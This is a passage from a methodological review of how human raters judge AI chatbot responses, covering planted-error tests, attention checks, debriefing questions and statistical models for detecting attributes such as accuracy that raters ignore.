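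A near-zero weight on a poor measure therefore doesn't prove that raters ignored the attribute. Before interpreting such a weight, researchers should have people who haven't seen the ratings judge the attribute in a sample of responses, and check that the measure agrees with their judgments. For the ibuprofen answers, the best measure of accuracy is a pharmacist's judgment of each one. Even with a perfect measure, an average weight near zero may combine raters who like the attribute with raters who dislike it. Researchers also need statistical models of repeated choices to distinguish raters who give an attribute little weight from those who ignore it entirely.

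### Specific requests and individual raters

Participants in PRISM also commented on each conversation in their own words, and these comments were more informative than the survey about how much weight they gave length. Chen and colleagues used simple rules to find requests for shorter or longer responses. People who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone who asked for shorter responses in half of their other conversations would have a length weight about three points lower than someone who made no such requests. The pattern also held when they used only earlier conversations. Relative priorities from the survey added no detectable information about length.

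This result leaves some questions unresolved. Requests in the same conversation had no detectable association with the length weight, which is odd if they express what the person wanted at the time. The rules also missed most requests, particularly indirect ones. Still, the result suggests asking raters directly whether an answer was too long, since their general priorities won't show this.

Participants who said they chose a response because it was factual usually also rated it as factual, but their reasons had little to do with the measured features of the text. So a reason may accurately describe how a response seemed to someone without identifying what made it seem that way. Participants also gave their reasons and ratings at the same time, so some may just have been keeping their answers consistent.

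A typical PRISM participant had six conversations, far too few to estimate weights for each rater and single out those who ignored something. People did seem to differ. If their length weights follow a bell curve with the spread that Chen and colleagues estimated, about 9% of people prefer shorter responses. But the researchers could not reliably tell which people had which weights. When they split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights in each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02.

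Correspondingly, information about individuals did little to improve predictions. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly, and the best personal information added 0.13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result from *PRISM-X* (2026), which re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

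### Citations in Search Arena

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations.

For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. In the logistic formula, one more unit of either gives an otherwise equal answer a 57% chance of winning. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations.

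This is plausible, because anyone can see that an answer has ten citations, but checking whether they support it means opening ten pages. It also fits Slovic's principle that people rely on what is explicitly displayed. But if the language model often confused supporting and irrelevant citations, the two weights would be similar even if users could tell the two kinds of citation apart. More thorough answers may also have more citations of both kinds. And 800 conversations may not contain enough contradictions to detect an effect, so users may well penalise the ones they notice. Settling these questions would take an experiment that changes only the citations, as others have done with assertiveness and accuracy.

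### A short debriefing

For AI responses, these results favour a few specific questions about a particular comparison. The rater should submit their choice first, so that they can't change it to fit their explanation. The following wording is a starting point for a pilot:

1. "How much of each answer did you read?" (All, most, some or none, separately for A and B.) People may skip a whole option as well as an attribute, a possibility that Mørkbak, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating alternative non-attendance and other decision processing strategies in food choice*, raised about choices between foods.

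2. "Did the two answers disagree about any facts? If so, which?" This should come before any mention of accuracy, and the answers should no longer be on the screen. Otherwise raters may go back and look.

3. "When you chose, how much did you consider each of these: accuracy, completeness, clarity, length, tone?" (Fully, partly or not at all.) At the end of a session, use "always", "sometimes" and "never" instead.

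4. For anything the rater did not fully consider: "What was the main reason?" (It doesn't matter to me here; the answers seemed equally good; I wanted to save time; I couldn't judge it; I don't think I should be asked to judge it; other.)

5. "Would the answer you chose have been better if it were shorter, longer or about the same length?"

Raters who say they fully considered everything should also get a version of question 4, such as which attribute mattered most and why. Otherwise, raters could finish sooner by claiming they had considered everything.

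No single answer is conclusive, but combinations can narrow down why a rater preferred B:

| What the rater says | Most likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed no disagreement, but fully considered accuracy | Missed at least one of the statements | The reading record, if there is one |
| Noticed the disagreement and fully considered accuracy | Believed B, or cared more about something else | Which statement the rater thinks is correct |
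| Noticed the disagreement, but did not consider accuracy, to save time | Saw the conflict and disregarded it | Whether the choice changes with more time |
| Could not judge accuracy | Lacked the knowledge | Whether a reference source changes the choice |
| Did not consider tone, because it doesn't matter here | Does not value it in this case | Nothing, if the study is about what people value |

The first row is the one most likely to mislead, because a researcher who asked only question 3 would count this rater as attentive.

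With enough raters, the researcher can group people by what they said mattered and compare the groups' choices, as Colombo and colleagues did. With the weights invented for the ibuprofen answers, raters who considered accuracy would choose A 75% of the time, and those who did not would choose it 29% of the time. About 20 independent ratings from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. If both groups choose A equally often, what raters said about accuracy doesn't predict their choices. If both choose it about 29% of the time, the raters who said they considered accuracy probably missed the warning or didn't believe it.

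## Testing attention with planted errors and known answers

Raters can't report a false statement they didn't notice, so the most direct test is to plant one. The researcher changes a single attribute of a response, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether people choose differently.

For the ibuprofen answers, a researcher could reverse the safety warning in answer A, so that both answers wrongly say that regular use makes no difference. A random half of the raters compare the original A with B, and the rest compare the reversed A with B. With the weights invented for the example, raters who consider accuracy choose the original A 75% of the time and the reversed A 29% of the time. Raters who overlook accuracy choose A 29% of the time in both cases. The share choosing A therefore falls by 46 percentage points if everyone considers accuracy, by 23 points if half do, and not at all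 if nobody does.

In a real study nobody knows the weights, so the researcher also has to find out how far choices would move if everyone noticed the change. One way is to repeat the comparison with extra raters and tell them beforehand which sentence matters and whether it is true. Then:

share who took the change into account ≈ fall among ordinary raters / fall among informed raters

If the share choosing A falls by 15 points among ordinary raters and 45 points among informed ones, about a third of the ordinary raters took the change into account. The true share may be higher, because pointing out a sentence probably makes people give it more weight than they otherwise would.

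If half the raters take accuracy into account, about 70 independent ratings of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance level. If only a fifth do, the researcher needs about 400 of each.

### Making a planted pair

1. Start with a real response and plant the kind of difference that the study is about. For a study of medical safety, a misspelled drug name is the wrong test.

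2. Change as few words as possible. Suppose the warning in answer A reads: "Taking ibuprofen regularly can raise your blood pressure and stop your medicine from working as well as it normally does." Replacing "can" with "won't" and "and" with "or" reverses the meaning and keeps the length at 20 words.

3. Edit any other sentence that depends on the changed one. If answer A goes on to recommend extra blood-pressure checks because of the ibuprofen, the reversed version contradicts itself, and a rater could spot the problem without knowing anything about the drug.

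4. Have two pharmacists, working separately, check both versions in full. Drop the pair if they disagree about which version is correct.

5. Ask people outside the study to rate the attributes that should not have changed, such as clarity and tone.

6. Mix the pair into ordinary work with the same layout, in a random position. Vary the topic and the place of the error from one planted pair to the next.

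7. When the study ends, tell raters which statements were false. Some of them may take blood-pressure medicine themselves.

The full check in step 4 is necessary because a response that nobody has edited may still be wrong. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, including 140 for which they had told the model to insert a factual error. Most of the answers they analysed contained an error, which is more than those 140 could account for.

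Their study also shows why agreement among raters can't serve as the answer key. The first raters agreed about 1,339 short sections of text, but they agreed that there was an error in only six of them. Judged against that key, just 2% of the errors that the AI model GPT-5 flagged counted as real. After medical experts or fact-checkers settled the disputed sections, the figure was 90%.

Qiu and colleagues provide a good model for step 5. They edited some responses to change only the form, then had people rate meaning and form separately. In the ibuprofen sentence, "won't" is firmer than "can", so the reversed version may also sound more confident. The outside raters should check whether it does.

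An AI model can help with these checks, but the researcher shouldn't rely on it alone. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd insertions in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model also reported insertions that were not in any of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". Anyone who uses a model for this should check every reported error against the text.

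### Two early experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023, when models wrote less well than they do now. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long and were either correct or had factual, spelling or grammatical errors. The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that did not follow the instructions.

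On Amazon's crowdsourcing site, 377 workers made 5,280 comparisons. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, made 200. Wu and Aji summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Converting their ratings back into percentages, with ties counted as half, shows how often each group would prefer a correct 100-word answer to a flawed one:

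| Flaw in the other answer | Crowd workers | Degree holders |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling errors | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical errors | 61% | 58% |
| Half the length | 67% | 68% |

The crowd workers rated a short, correct answer below a longer one with several major factual errors. Given a choice between the two, they would pick the longer answer about 58% of the time, compared with about 31% for the degree holders.

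Random clicking alone doesn't explain this. If crowd workers had only been choosing more randomly than the degree holders, they should also have favored longer answers less, but both groups preferred the longer answer about equally often. Even when crowd workers rated accuracy separately, they scored short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones.

Some of the major errors were hard to miss, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress. Wu and Aji made the crowd workers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary pace. GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the answers could differ in their advice as well as their errors, and the comparisons isolate the effect of the errors less well than a two-word edit would. The degree holders judged each kind of answer only about 33 times,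 so their percentages are rough.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied the style of responses and left the errors to the models. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or technical language. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions. Crowd workers marked whether each response had a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer:

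| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers reported a factual error | The researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found almost twice as many errors in the authoritative responses as in the cautious ones. In the cautious responses, crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in the authoritative ones they reported fewer than a tenth as many, so they thought the authoritative responses were the most accurate.

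The gap between crowd workers and researchers is too large to be chance. The differences between styles are less certain, because the researchers checked at most about 60 responses in each style. The instructions also changed more than the tone of the responses. For example, the cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong.

The crowd workers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they also had to check both responses for several other kinds of error.

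Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that this bias affects training. Raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, so training on such scores could make models more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with on-policy RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which learned from preference scores in a different way. The researchers call this preliminary evidence. The two models also differ in maker and training data, so a proper test would train the same model both ways.

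### Newer responses and expert raters

In a more recent study, Cecil and Freedman used answers that three models released in 2025 wrote to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first raters, who were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers, judged each answer as a whole and then went through it section by section. GPT-5 checked the same sections, and Cecil and Freedman sent 834 of them, mostly disputed ones, to medical experts and fact-checkers for a decision.

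The first raters had caught about 20% of the errors that these judges confirmed. GPT-5 caught 71% of those confirmed by the medical experts and 80% of those confirmed by the fact-checkers. This comparison favours GPT-5, because its findings helped decide which sections the judges saw. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose findings were not used to choose the sections, caught about 59% and 65% of the two sets.

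The 20% figure probably makes the raters look worse than they were. The judges had read GPT-5's comments as well as the raters', and some of the confirmed errors were faulty citations or missing information, which the raters had not been asked to look for. Still, many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their judgements, the medical experts saw a major error before reading any comments.

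The medical professionals among the first raters caught an even smaller share of the errors than the students and AI researchers did. One possible reason is that the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgement, while the professionals could rely on memory. The study didn't assign this requirement at random, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

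Many of these errors did not show up in the overall ratings. Among answers with three or more sections that every first rater had called fully accurate, most had an error in at least one section. This is more worrying than the 20% for a study that collects only overall ratings, because it has no section-by-section record to correct.

Researchers can also plant a falsehood in the question. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about things that did not exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Le Chat described the charter as though it were real. Gemini denied that it existed but went on to list changes in UNESCO's policy, and none of the three evaluators objected. The evaluators were academics on the research team who knew the study's purpose.

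This study had only three evaluators and reports no detection rates, so it can only illustrate the problem. Also, a researcher who puts a false premise in a question can't control how the chatbot responds to it. Although this method is good for testing chatbots, editing the answers is a better way to test raters.

### What an attention check can and can't detect

Many rating studies include attention checks, items that any attentive rater should get right. A rater may see two identical responses and have to mark a tie, or find an instruction such as "choose B for this item". These checks catch people who click at random, but passing them is weak evidence that someone noticed a particular attribute, because a rater can usually pass after reading a line or two.

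In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, some pairs included a response to a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority were paying attention. Yet in their second experiment, which recruited and paid raters in much the same way, people missed most of the factual errors. Raters can see within seconds that an answer about sloe gin doesn't belong under a question about headphones, but to notice that the recipe is wrong, they have to read carefully and know or look up the right one.

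The mismatched pairs also changed how raters judged other attributes. Raters marked the misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although an off-topic response can be accurate and consistent. Similarly, someone confirming a planted pair who spots the false statement about ibuprofen may decide that the whole answer is unclear. Each person who helps confirm a pair should therefore see only one version and rate only one attribute.

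A harder check is whether people recognise their own choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 raters chose between AI responses and then explained each choice on a new page. In four of each rater's trials, the page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Raters did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. But a rater could fail this test after weighing every attribute carefully, because it measures whether people remember and defend a choice. The raters could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some of their explanations still matched their original choice.

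### Setting a pass mark

To score individual raters, a researcher needs several pairs with a known answer. The original A and the reversed A can form such a pair because they differ only in accuracy. Showing two nearly identical texts side by side turns the task into spotting the difference, so it is better to reword the rest of one version and then confirm again that only accuracy differs.

Suppose a rater has probability p of being right on each of n pairs. The chance of getting exactly k right is:

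C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. With five pairs and a pass mark of four, a rater who guesses passes with probability (5 + 1) / 32, or 19%. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or 92%. Other marks strike a different balance:

| How often the rater is right | Passes with 4 of 5 | Passes with 5 of 5 | Passes with 8 of 10 |
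|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 3% | 5% |
| 70% | 53% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 93% |

Requiring raters to get all five test pairs right would catch almost everyone who guesses, but it would also reject 41% of the raters who are right 90% of the time. Requiring eight out of ten lets through far fewer guessers than requiring four out of five and passes slightly more of the good raters, but the test takes twice as long.

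When bad raters are rare, many of the raters who fail even a sensible pass mark are good ones. If one rater in ten guesses and the others are right 90% of the time, about 15% of raters will fail a pass mark of four out of five, and nearly half of those who fail will be good raters. This is a reason to be cautious about excluding raters who fail.

The five pairs should also all test the same attribute. Suppose a researcher uses one pair each for accuracy, completeness, clarity, brevity and tone. A rater who never checks facts has to guess on the accuracy pair, but if they are right 95% of the time on the other four, they will still score at least four out of five 90% of the time, and the researcher could judge them attentive.

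Testing raters with long answers can take too much time. Reading and checking five pairs as long as the ibuprofen example would take 36 minutes of a 45-minute session. Researchers can spread the pairs over several sessions, or they can give each rater one planted pair and stop scoring individuals. One pair per rater is enough to estimate how often the group misses that kind of error.

### How planted errors can mislead

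A planted error may be too obvious to be a good test of attention. Raters who catch an absurd recommendation may still miss a plausible false reassurance near the end of a long answer. Researchers can make planted errors more realistic by copying the size, position and tone of real errors that experts found in earlier responses.

Raters may also learn what to look for. Someone who has found two reversed safety warnings will probably search the next answer for a third, so their score on planted pairs will overstate their attention to everything else. Hosking and colleagues found a related effect: people's overall scores were more closely related to a list of errors if they had just checked the responses for those errors. Researchers can compare each rater's result on the first planted pair with their results on later ones. If detection rises from 40% on the first pair to 80% on the fourth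 while ordinary work looks the same, 40% is the better estimate of raters' usual attention.

Some errors test knowledge more than attention. A rater can read the reversed ibuprofen warning carefully and still believe it. To separate the two causes of missed errors, a researcher could show some raters the ordinary text, highlight the sentence for others, and give a third group the highlighted sentence with a reliable source. Suppose the reversal lowers the share choosing A by 10 percentage points with the ordinary text, 15 with highlighting, and 45 with both highlighting and the source. Most of the misses would then come from a lack of knowledge rather than careless reading.

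Finally, a rater may paste both answers into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's choice. Planted factual errors are a poor defence, because an AI model may find more of them than an honest rater does, as GPT-5 did in Cecil and Freedman's study. Testing whether raters notice a false account of their own choice has the same weakness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, nine of fifteen AI models almost never accepted such an account as long as their earlier answer was still in the conversation. A researcher who kept only the highest-scoring raters could therefore keep the ones who used a chatbot.

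How much this matters depends on the study's purpose. When raters judge whether ibuprofen is safe to take with another medicine, a chatbot's help might even make their judgments more accurate, though the researcher would no longer be measuring what people notice. But ratings made with a chatbot's help are useless for finding out which answer people prefer.

Reading records are more useful than planted errors for detecting raters who use a chatbot. A rater who reports an error at the end of an answer without scrolling that far probably had help, though copying a whole page may leave no trace in a scrolling record. Researchers can also compare each rater's choices with a chatbot's on ordinary pairs that differ mainly in taste. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.51) than either did with any group of people (kappa at most 0.14). Those models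 are old, so a study would need to measure the gap again with current ones. If one rater matches a chatbot far more closely than the others do, that deserves a follow-up, such as a short supervised session, but some people simply share the chatbot's tastes.

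## Inferring from choices which attributes were ignored

A rater's ordinary choices are also evidence of what the rater ignored. If someone picks the more accurate response only half the time over many comparisons, accuracy probably plays no part in their choices. Researchers who run choice experiments use statistical models to estimate how many people ignore an attribute, which they call inferred non-attendance. The models require several choices from each person but no extra questions or equipment. They also don't reliably distinguish people who ignore an attribute from people who care about it only a little.

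### Why one choice per rater is not enough

Suppose 60% of raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and the other 40% ignore it. They compare pairs in which one response is more accurate by one unit and the two are otherwise equal. By the logistic formula, raters who consider accuracy choose the more accurate response 88% of the time, and the others choose it half the time. Overall, it wins 73% of comparisons:

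0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.73

Fitting a model that treats all raters alike gives the single weight that produces 73%, which is ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1, even though no rater in the group has that weight.

If each rater judges one such pair, the data can't reveal the mistake, because a group in which everyone has a weight of 1 would also choose the more accurate response 73% of the time. With ten pairs each, the two groups look different. If everyone had a weight of 1, the number of pairs a rater gets right would have a variance of 10 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 2.0. In the mixed group, the variance is:

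0.6 × 10 × 0.88 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 10² × 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.88 − 0.50)² ≈ 5.1

The first two terms are due to chance. The last term, about two-thirds of the total, is the difference between raters who consider accuracy and raters who don't.

| Pairs right out of ten | Raters in the mixed group | Raters if everyone had a weight of 1 | Chance that a rater with this score in the mixed group ignores accuracy |
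|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 9 | 23% | 16% | 2% |
| 8 | 16% | 26% | 11% |
| 7 | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| 6 | 9% | 17% | 87% |
| 5 | 10% | 8% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 15% | 3% | Over 99% |

A score of seven gives almost no information about which kind of rater someone is. Even in this simplified example, assigning every rater to the more likely kind would misclassify about 8% of them. The method is therefore better at estimating how many raters ignore an attribute than at identifying which ones do.

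### The latent-class model

The usual model sorts people into latent classes, each with its own pattern of ignored attributes. They are called latent because the researcher never observes which class a person belongs to. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2013) sets out the standard version, which we can build in three steps for raters comparing two responses.

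Start with the weighted sum and add a switch for each attribute. Let d be how much better response A is than B on an attribute, and let z be 1 if a class considers that attribute and 0 if it ignores it. For someone in class s:

P(A | s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁d₁ + w₂z₂d₂ + … ))

The weights w are the same in every class, and only the switches differ.

The next step is to multiply the probabilities of all the choices one rater made. The model assumes a rater stays in one class throughout, so the same switches apply to each choice.

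Finally, since the class is unknown, average over the classes. If π is the share of raters in a class, the likelihood of rater n's choices is:

Lₙ = Σₛ πₛ × Πₜ P(choice of rater n in comparison t | s)

For a rater in the example who got the first nine pairs right and the tenth wrong, this likelihood is 0.6 × 0.88⁹ × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.023. The software multiplies the likelihoods of all the raters and searches for the weights and shares that make the product as large as possible. The search can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall, so Hess and colleagues ran it several times from different starting values.

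With K attributes, there are 2ᴷ classes, which means 32 for five attributes and 1,024 for ten. People in one class consider every attribute. People in another ignore them all and choose at random, and this class should include those who click without reading. Because the class shares add up to one, a model with five attributes has 31 shares to estimate, and a model with ten has 1,023. Few rating studies have enough raters to estimate that many.

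Some researchers drop classes as they fit the model. For the British health managers, *Decision heuristic or preference?* started with all 32 classes and dropped those with a share below 0.1%. This left 23 classes for managers who knew the support service and 15 for those who didn't. Healthcare Economist's *What is attribute non-attendance?* describes Lagarde's approach, which starts with classes whose members ignore at most one attribute. The researcher drops the empty classes, adds ones whose members ignore more attributes, and fits the model again. Both approaches use the same data to choose the classes and to estimate their sizes, so the final shares can look more certain than they are.

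### Treating each attribute separately

Hole (2011), in *A discrete choice model with endogenous attribute attendance*, keeps all the classes but needs far fewer numbers. The model assumes that whether someone ignores one attribute is independent of whether they ignore another. If 60% of raters consider accuracy and 30% consider tone, the shares follow by multiplication:

| | Considers tone | Ignores tone |
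|---|---|---|
| Considers accuracy | 18% | 42% |
| Ignores accuracy | 12% | 28% |

Five attributes then need five numbers instead of 31, and ten need ten instead of 1,023.

In a 2010 working paper, Hole applied the model to 425 patients choosing between appointments with British family doctors. He estimated that 40% of patients ignored how thorough the examination would be, 40% ignored the waiting time and 70% ignored the cost. The model fitted much better than one that assumed everyone considered every attribute, and it lowered the estimate of what patients would pay for a thorough examination from about £29 to £16.

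The model estimated that 100% of patients considered the doctor's manner, but the weight it estimated for manner was indistinguishable from zero. If an attribute makes no difference even to people who consider it, the method can't estimate from choices how many people ignored it, because considering it and ignoring it lead to the same choices. Similarly, a study of AI responses might not be able to estimate how many raters ignored tone if tone never affects which response they choose.

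It is convenient to assume that raters ignore each attribute independently, and Hess and colleagues found that this assumption made their models more stable and only slightly worse at fitting the data. It is harder to defend for long AI responses, because a rater who stops at the summary of an ibuprofen answer misses evidence about both accuracy and completeness. In the table above, if everyone who ignores accuracy is in a hurry and ignores tone too, the share ignoring both is 40%, rather than the 28% implied by independence.

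In *Specification issues in a generalised random parameters attribute nonattendance model*, Collins, Rose and Hensher (2013) say that researchers using the usual models must either estimate a very large number of shares, one for each combination of ignored attributes, or assume that people ignore each attribute independently of the others. The model in *A model for the simultaneous inference of attribute nonattendance and taste heterogeneity* allows a compromise, which is to link certain attributes that people may ignore together and treat the rest as independent. For AI responses, accuracy and completeness would be natural attributes to link, because judging either one requires reading to the end.

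### Ignoring an attribute or caring little about it

The main objection to these models is that the zero-weight class also includes people whose weight is small but not zero. Suppose nobody ignores accuracy, but 60% of raters give it a weight of 2 and 40% give it a weight of 0.4. The second group chooses the more accurate response 60% of the time. A model that allows only zero and one other weight can't represent both groups. If it matches the average and spread of the scores over ten pairs, it will wrongly estimate that 21% of raters ignore accuracy and that the rest give it a weight of about 1.65.

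More data from the same people would help, but each person would have to make many comparisons. It takes about 200 comparisons of this kind to tell whether one rater chooses the more accurate response 60% of the time or only 50%. With 600-word answers, that is more than 17 hours of reading.

Hess and colleagues tested how much this matters in three choice experiments. They first replaced the fixed zero with a second weight estimated from the data. If many people really ignored an attribute, its second weight should have been close to zero. For most attributes it wasn't, and the freer model fitted better. This casts doubt on some earlier results, including two environmental studies in which 61% and 90% of people appeared to ignore the cost.

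The freer model can make the opposite mistake, however. If only a few people ignore an attribute, it may group them with people who care a little and report that nobody ignores it. Hess and colleagues therefore also combined the two ideas. Their combined model keeps the class with a weight of zero, but lets the weights of everyone else vary continuously from person to person:

Lₙ = Σₛ πₛ × ∫ Πₜ P(choice of rater n in comparison t | s, w) f(w) dw

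Here f describes how the weights are spread across people. The software approximates the integral by drawing many sets of weights from f and averaging the results. In the three experiments, accounting for this spread substantially reduced the estimated share of people ignoring attributes, in some cases to zero.

Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013), in *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, give a detailed example. They asked 571 Norwegian doctors to choose twelve times between two medicines for a patient, and afterwards asked which attributes the doctors had ignored. The table compares what the doctors said with what two models inferred from their choices:

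| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Inferred, same weight for everyone who considers it | Inferred, weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% |
| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | 1% | 0% (fixed) |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Doctor's own experience | 26% | 27% | 3% |

Most of the apparent tendency to ignore total cost, effectiveness and experience disappeared once the weights could vary. The researchers fixed one share at zero because the model would not otherwise reach a solution.

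How well the models fitted gives another reason for caution. Hole and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, so that lower is better:

| Do weights vary between doctors? | Can doctors ignore attributes? | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,432 |
| No | Yes | 4,959 |
| Yes | No | 4,849 |
| Yes | Yes | 4,844 |

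There is some evidence that doctors ignored attributes, but far less than a comparison of the first two rows alone suggests. Letting the weights vary improves the fit more than allowing for ignored attributes does. Once the weights vary, also allowing for ignored attributes lowers the BIC by only 5, though it improves a second criterion, which has a milder penalty, by 22.

Other studies reach similar conclusions but differ on how much non-attendance remains. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* also warns that the usual latent-class models exaggerate non-attendance because they can't distinguish ignoring an attribute from valuing it little. However, *A model for the simultaneous inference of attribute nonattendance and taste heterogeneity* let weights vary in an experiment on short flights and still found some non-attendance for every attribute.

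Letting weights vary does not fully answer the objection. Hess and colleagues say only that it reduces the risk of confusing a low weight with an ignored attribute. The researcher has to choose a shape for the spread of weights, and if that shape puts many people very close to zero, the model can treat people who ignore the attribute as if they gave it a very small weight. With only ten or so choices per person, the researcher may not be able to tell from the data which shape is right.

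### Looking for reasons outside the choices

*Decision heuristic or preference?* also used transcripts of discussion groups that other researchers had held with 23 senior health managers before the choice experiment, to decide which attributes to include. The transcripts contained 47 statements in which managers said a particular support service was of no use to them. Some found the service too bureaucratic, some preferred to deal with problems themselves, and some had asked for advice before and found it unhelpful.

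These complaints are consistent with the managers' choices. The model estimated that 37% of the managers who had used the service ignored advice, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. For clinical assessments, which few managers in either group had experienced, the difference was less than one percentage point.

The discussions make it more plausible that some managers gave advice zero weight, but they can't confirm it. The managers in the groups did not take part in the experiment, and someone who calls a service useless may still prefer a package that includes it when all else is equal. The paper's model also gave everyone who considered an attribute the same weight, so its estimates may count people who gave an attribute a small weight as having ignored it, as the paper acknowledges.

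The reason raters ignored an attribute affects the estimate of what the whole group values. If the 40% of raters in the first example ignored accuracy to save effort, they may care about it as much as everyone else, which would make the group's average weight 2. If they don't value accuracy, the average is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In the managers' case, choosing between these two assumptions changed the estimated value of a package of support by 8% to 30%.

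The difference between ignoring an attribute and barely caring about it matters much less for predicting which response will win. In the ibuprofen example, the two kinds of rater choose the more accurate answer almost equally often. A researcher who wants to know whether to trust the ratings on accuracy can treat both as the same problem.

### Comparing inferred and stated non-attendance

Asking people what they ignored might seem a good way to check the models, but the answers have the same ambiguity. In Hess's survey of rail travellers, people who said they had ignored an attribute still gave it some weight:

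| Attribute | Value to people who said they considered it | Value to people who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket flexibility | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | £5.02 | £1.00 |

On average, travellers who said they ignored an attribute seem to have given it a fifth to a third as much weight as those who didn't say so. Some of them may have ignored it completely, and some may have given it moderate weight.

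Hole and colleagues tested whether such answers add information beyond the choices themselves, by letting each doctor's chance of ignoring an attribute in the model depend on what the doctor had said. This made the model fit the choices considerably better. Among doctors who said they had ignored the total cost, an estimated 50% had done so, compared with 3% of those who said they had considered it. For the patient's preference, the figures were 79% and 13%. The answers were therefore informative, but not reliable enough to take literally.

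The cost to the patient was an exception. A quarter of the doctors said they had ignored it, but their choices showed little sign of this. Hole and colleagues suggest the doctors may have wanted to signal that a patient's expenses were not their main concern. Raters of AI responses could have similar motives. For example, a rater may prefer not to admit that a friendly tone influenced their view of a medical answer.

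Rodríguez-Entrena, Villanueva and Gómez-Limón (2017), in *The effect of attribute non-attendance on choice experiments investigating agri-environmental scheme design*, compared the two methods person by person. They analysed the choices of 261 Spanish olive farmers, who each chose eight times between two environmental schemes and no scheme. They used each farmer's choices to estimate a distribution for the weight that farmer gave each attribute, rather than using latent classes. They counted an attribute as ignored if the distribution's standard deviation was more than twice its mean. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and it can easily misclassify a farmer whose weight is small or hard to estimate.

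The researchers left out one attribute, monitoring, because it had little influence on anyone. For the other five, the two methods gave the same verdict about a farmer 64% of the time on average. This sounds moderately good, but much of it is what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published percentages, is low for every attribute:

| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Inferred to ignore it | Same verdict | Kappa |
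|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of cover crops | 46% | 19–21% | 60% | 0.15 |
| Management of cover crops | 48% | 18% | 60% | 0.19 |
| Ecological focus areas | 40% | 22% | 67% | 0.26 |
| Joining with other farmers | 54% | 20% | 56% | 0.16 |
| Payment | 19% | 6% | 79% | 0.07 |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for the area of cover crops.) The methods agreed most often about payment, but only because both classified most farmers as having considered it. They hardly agreed on which farmers had ignored it.

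Farmers said they ignored attributes much more often than their choices implied. This may be partly because they were asked which attributes had influenced their choices. A farmer could consider an attribute carefully and still truthfully say that it never changed which option they chose.

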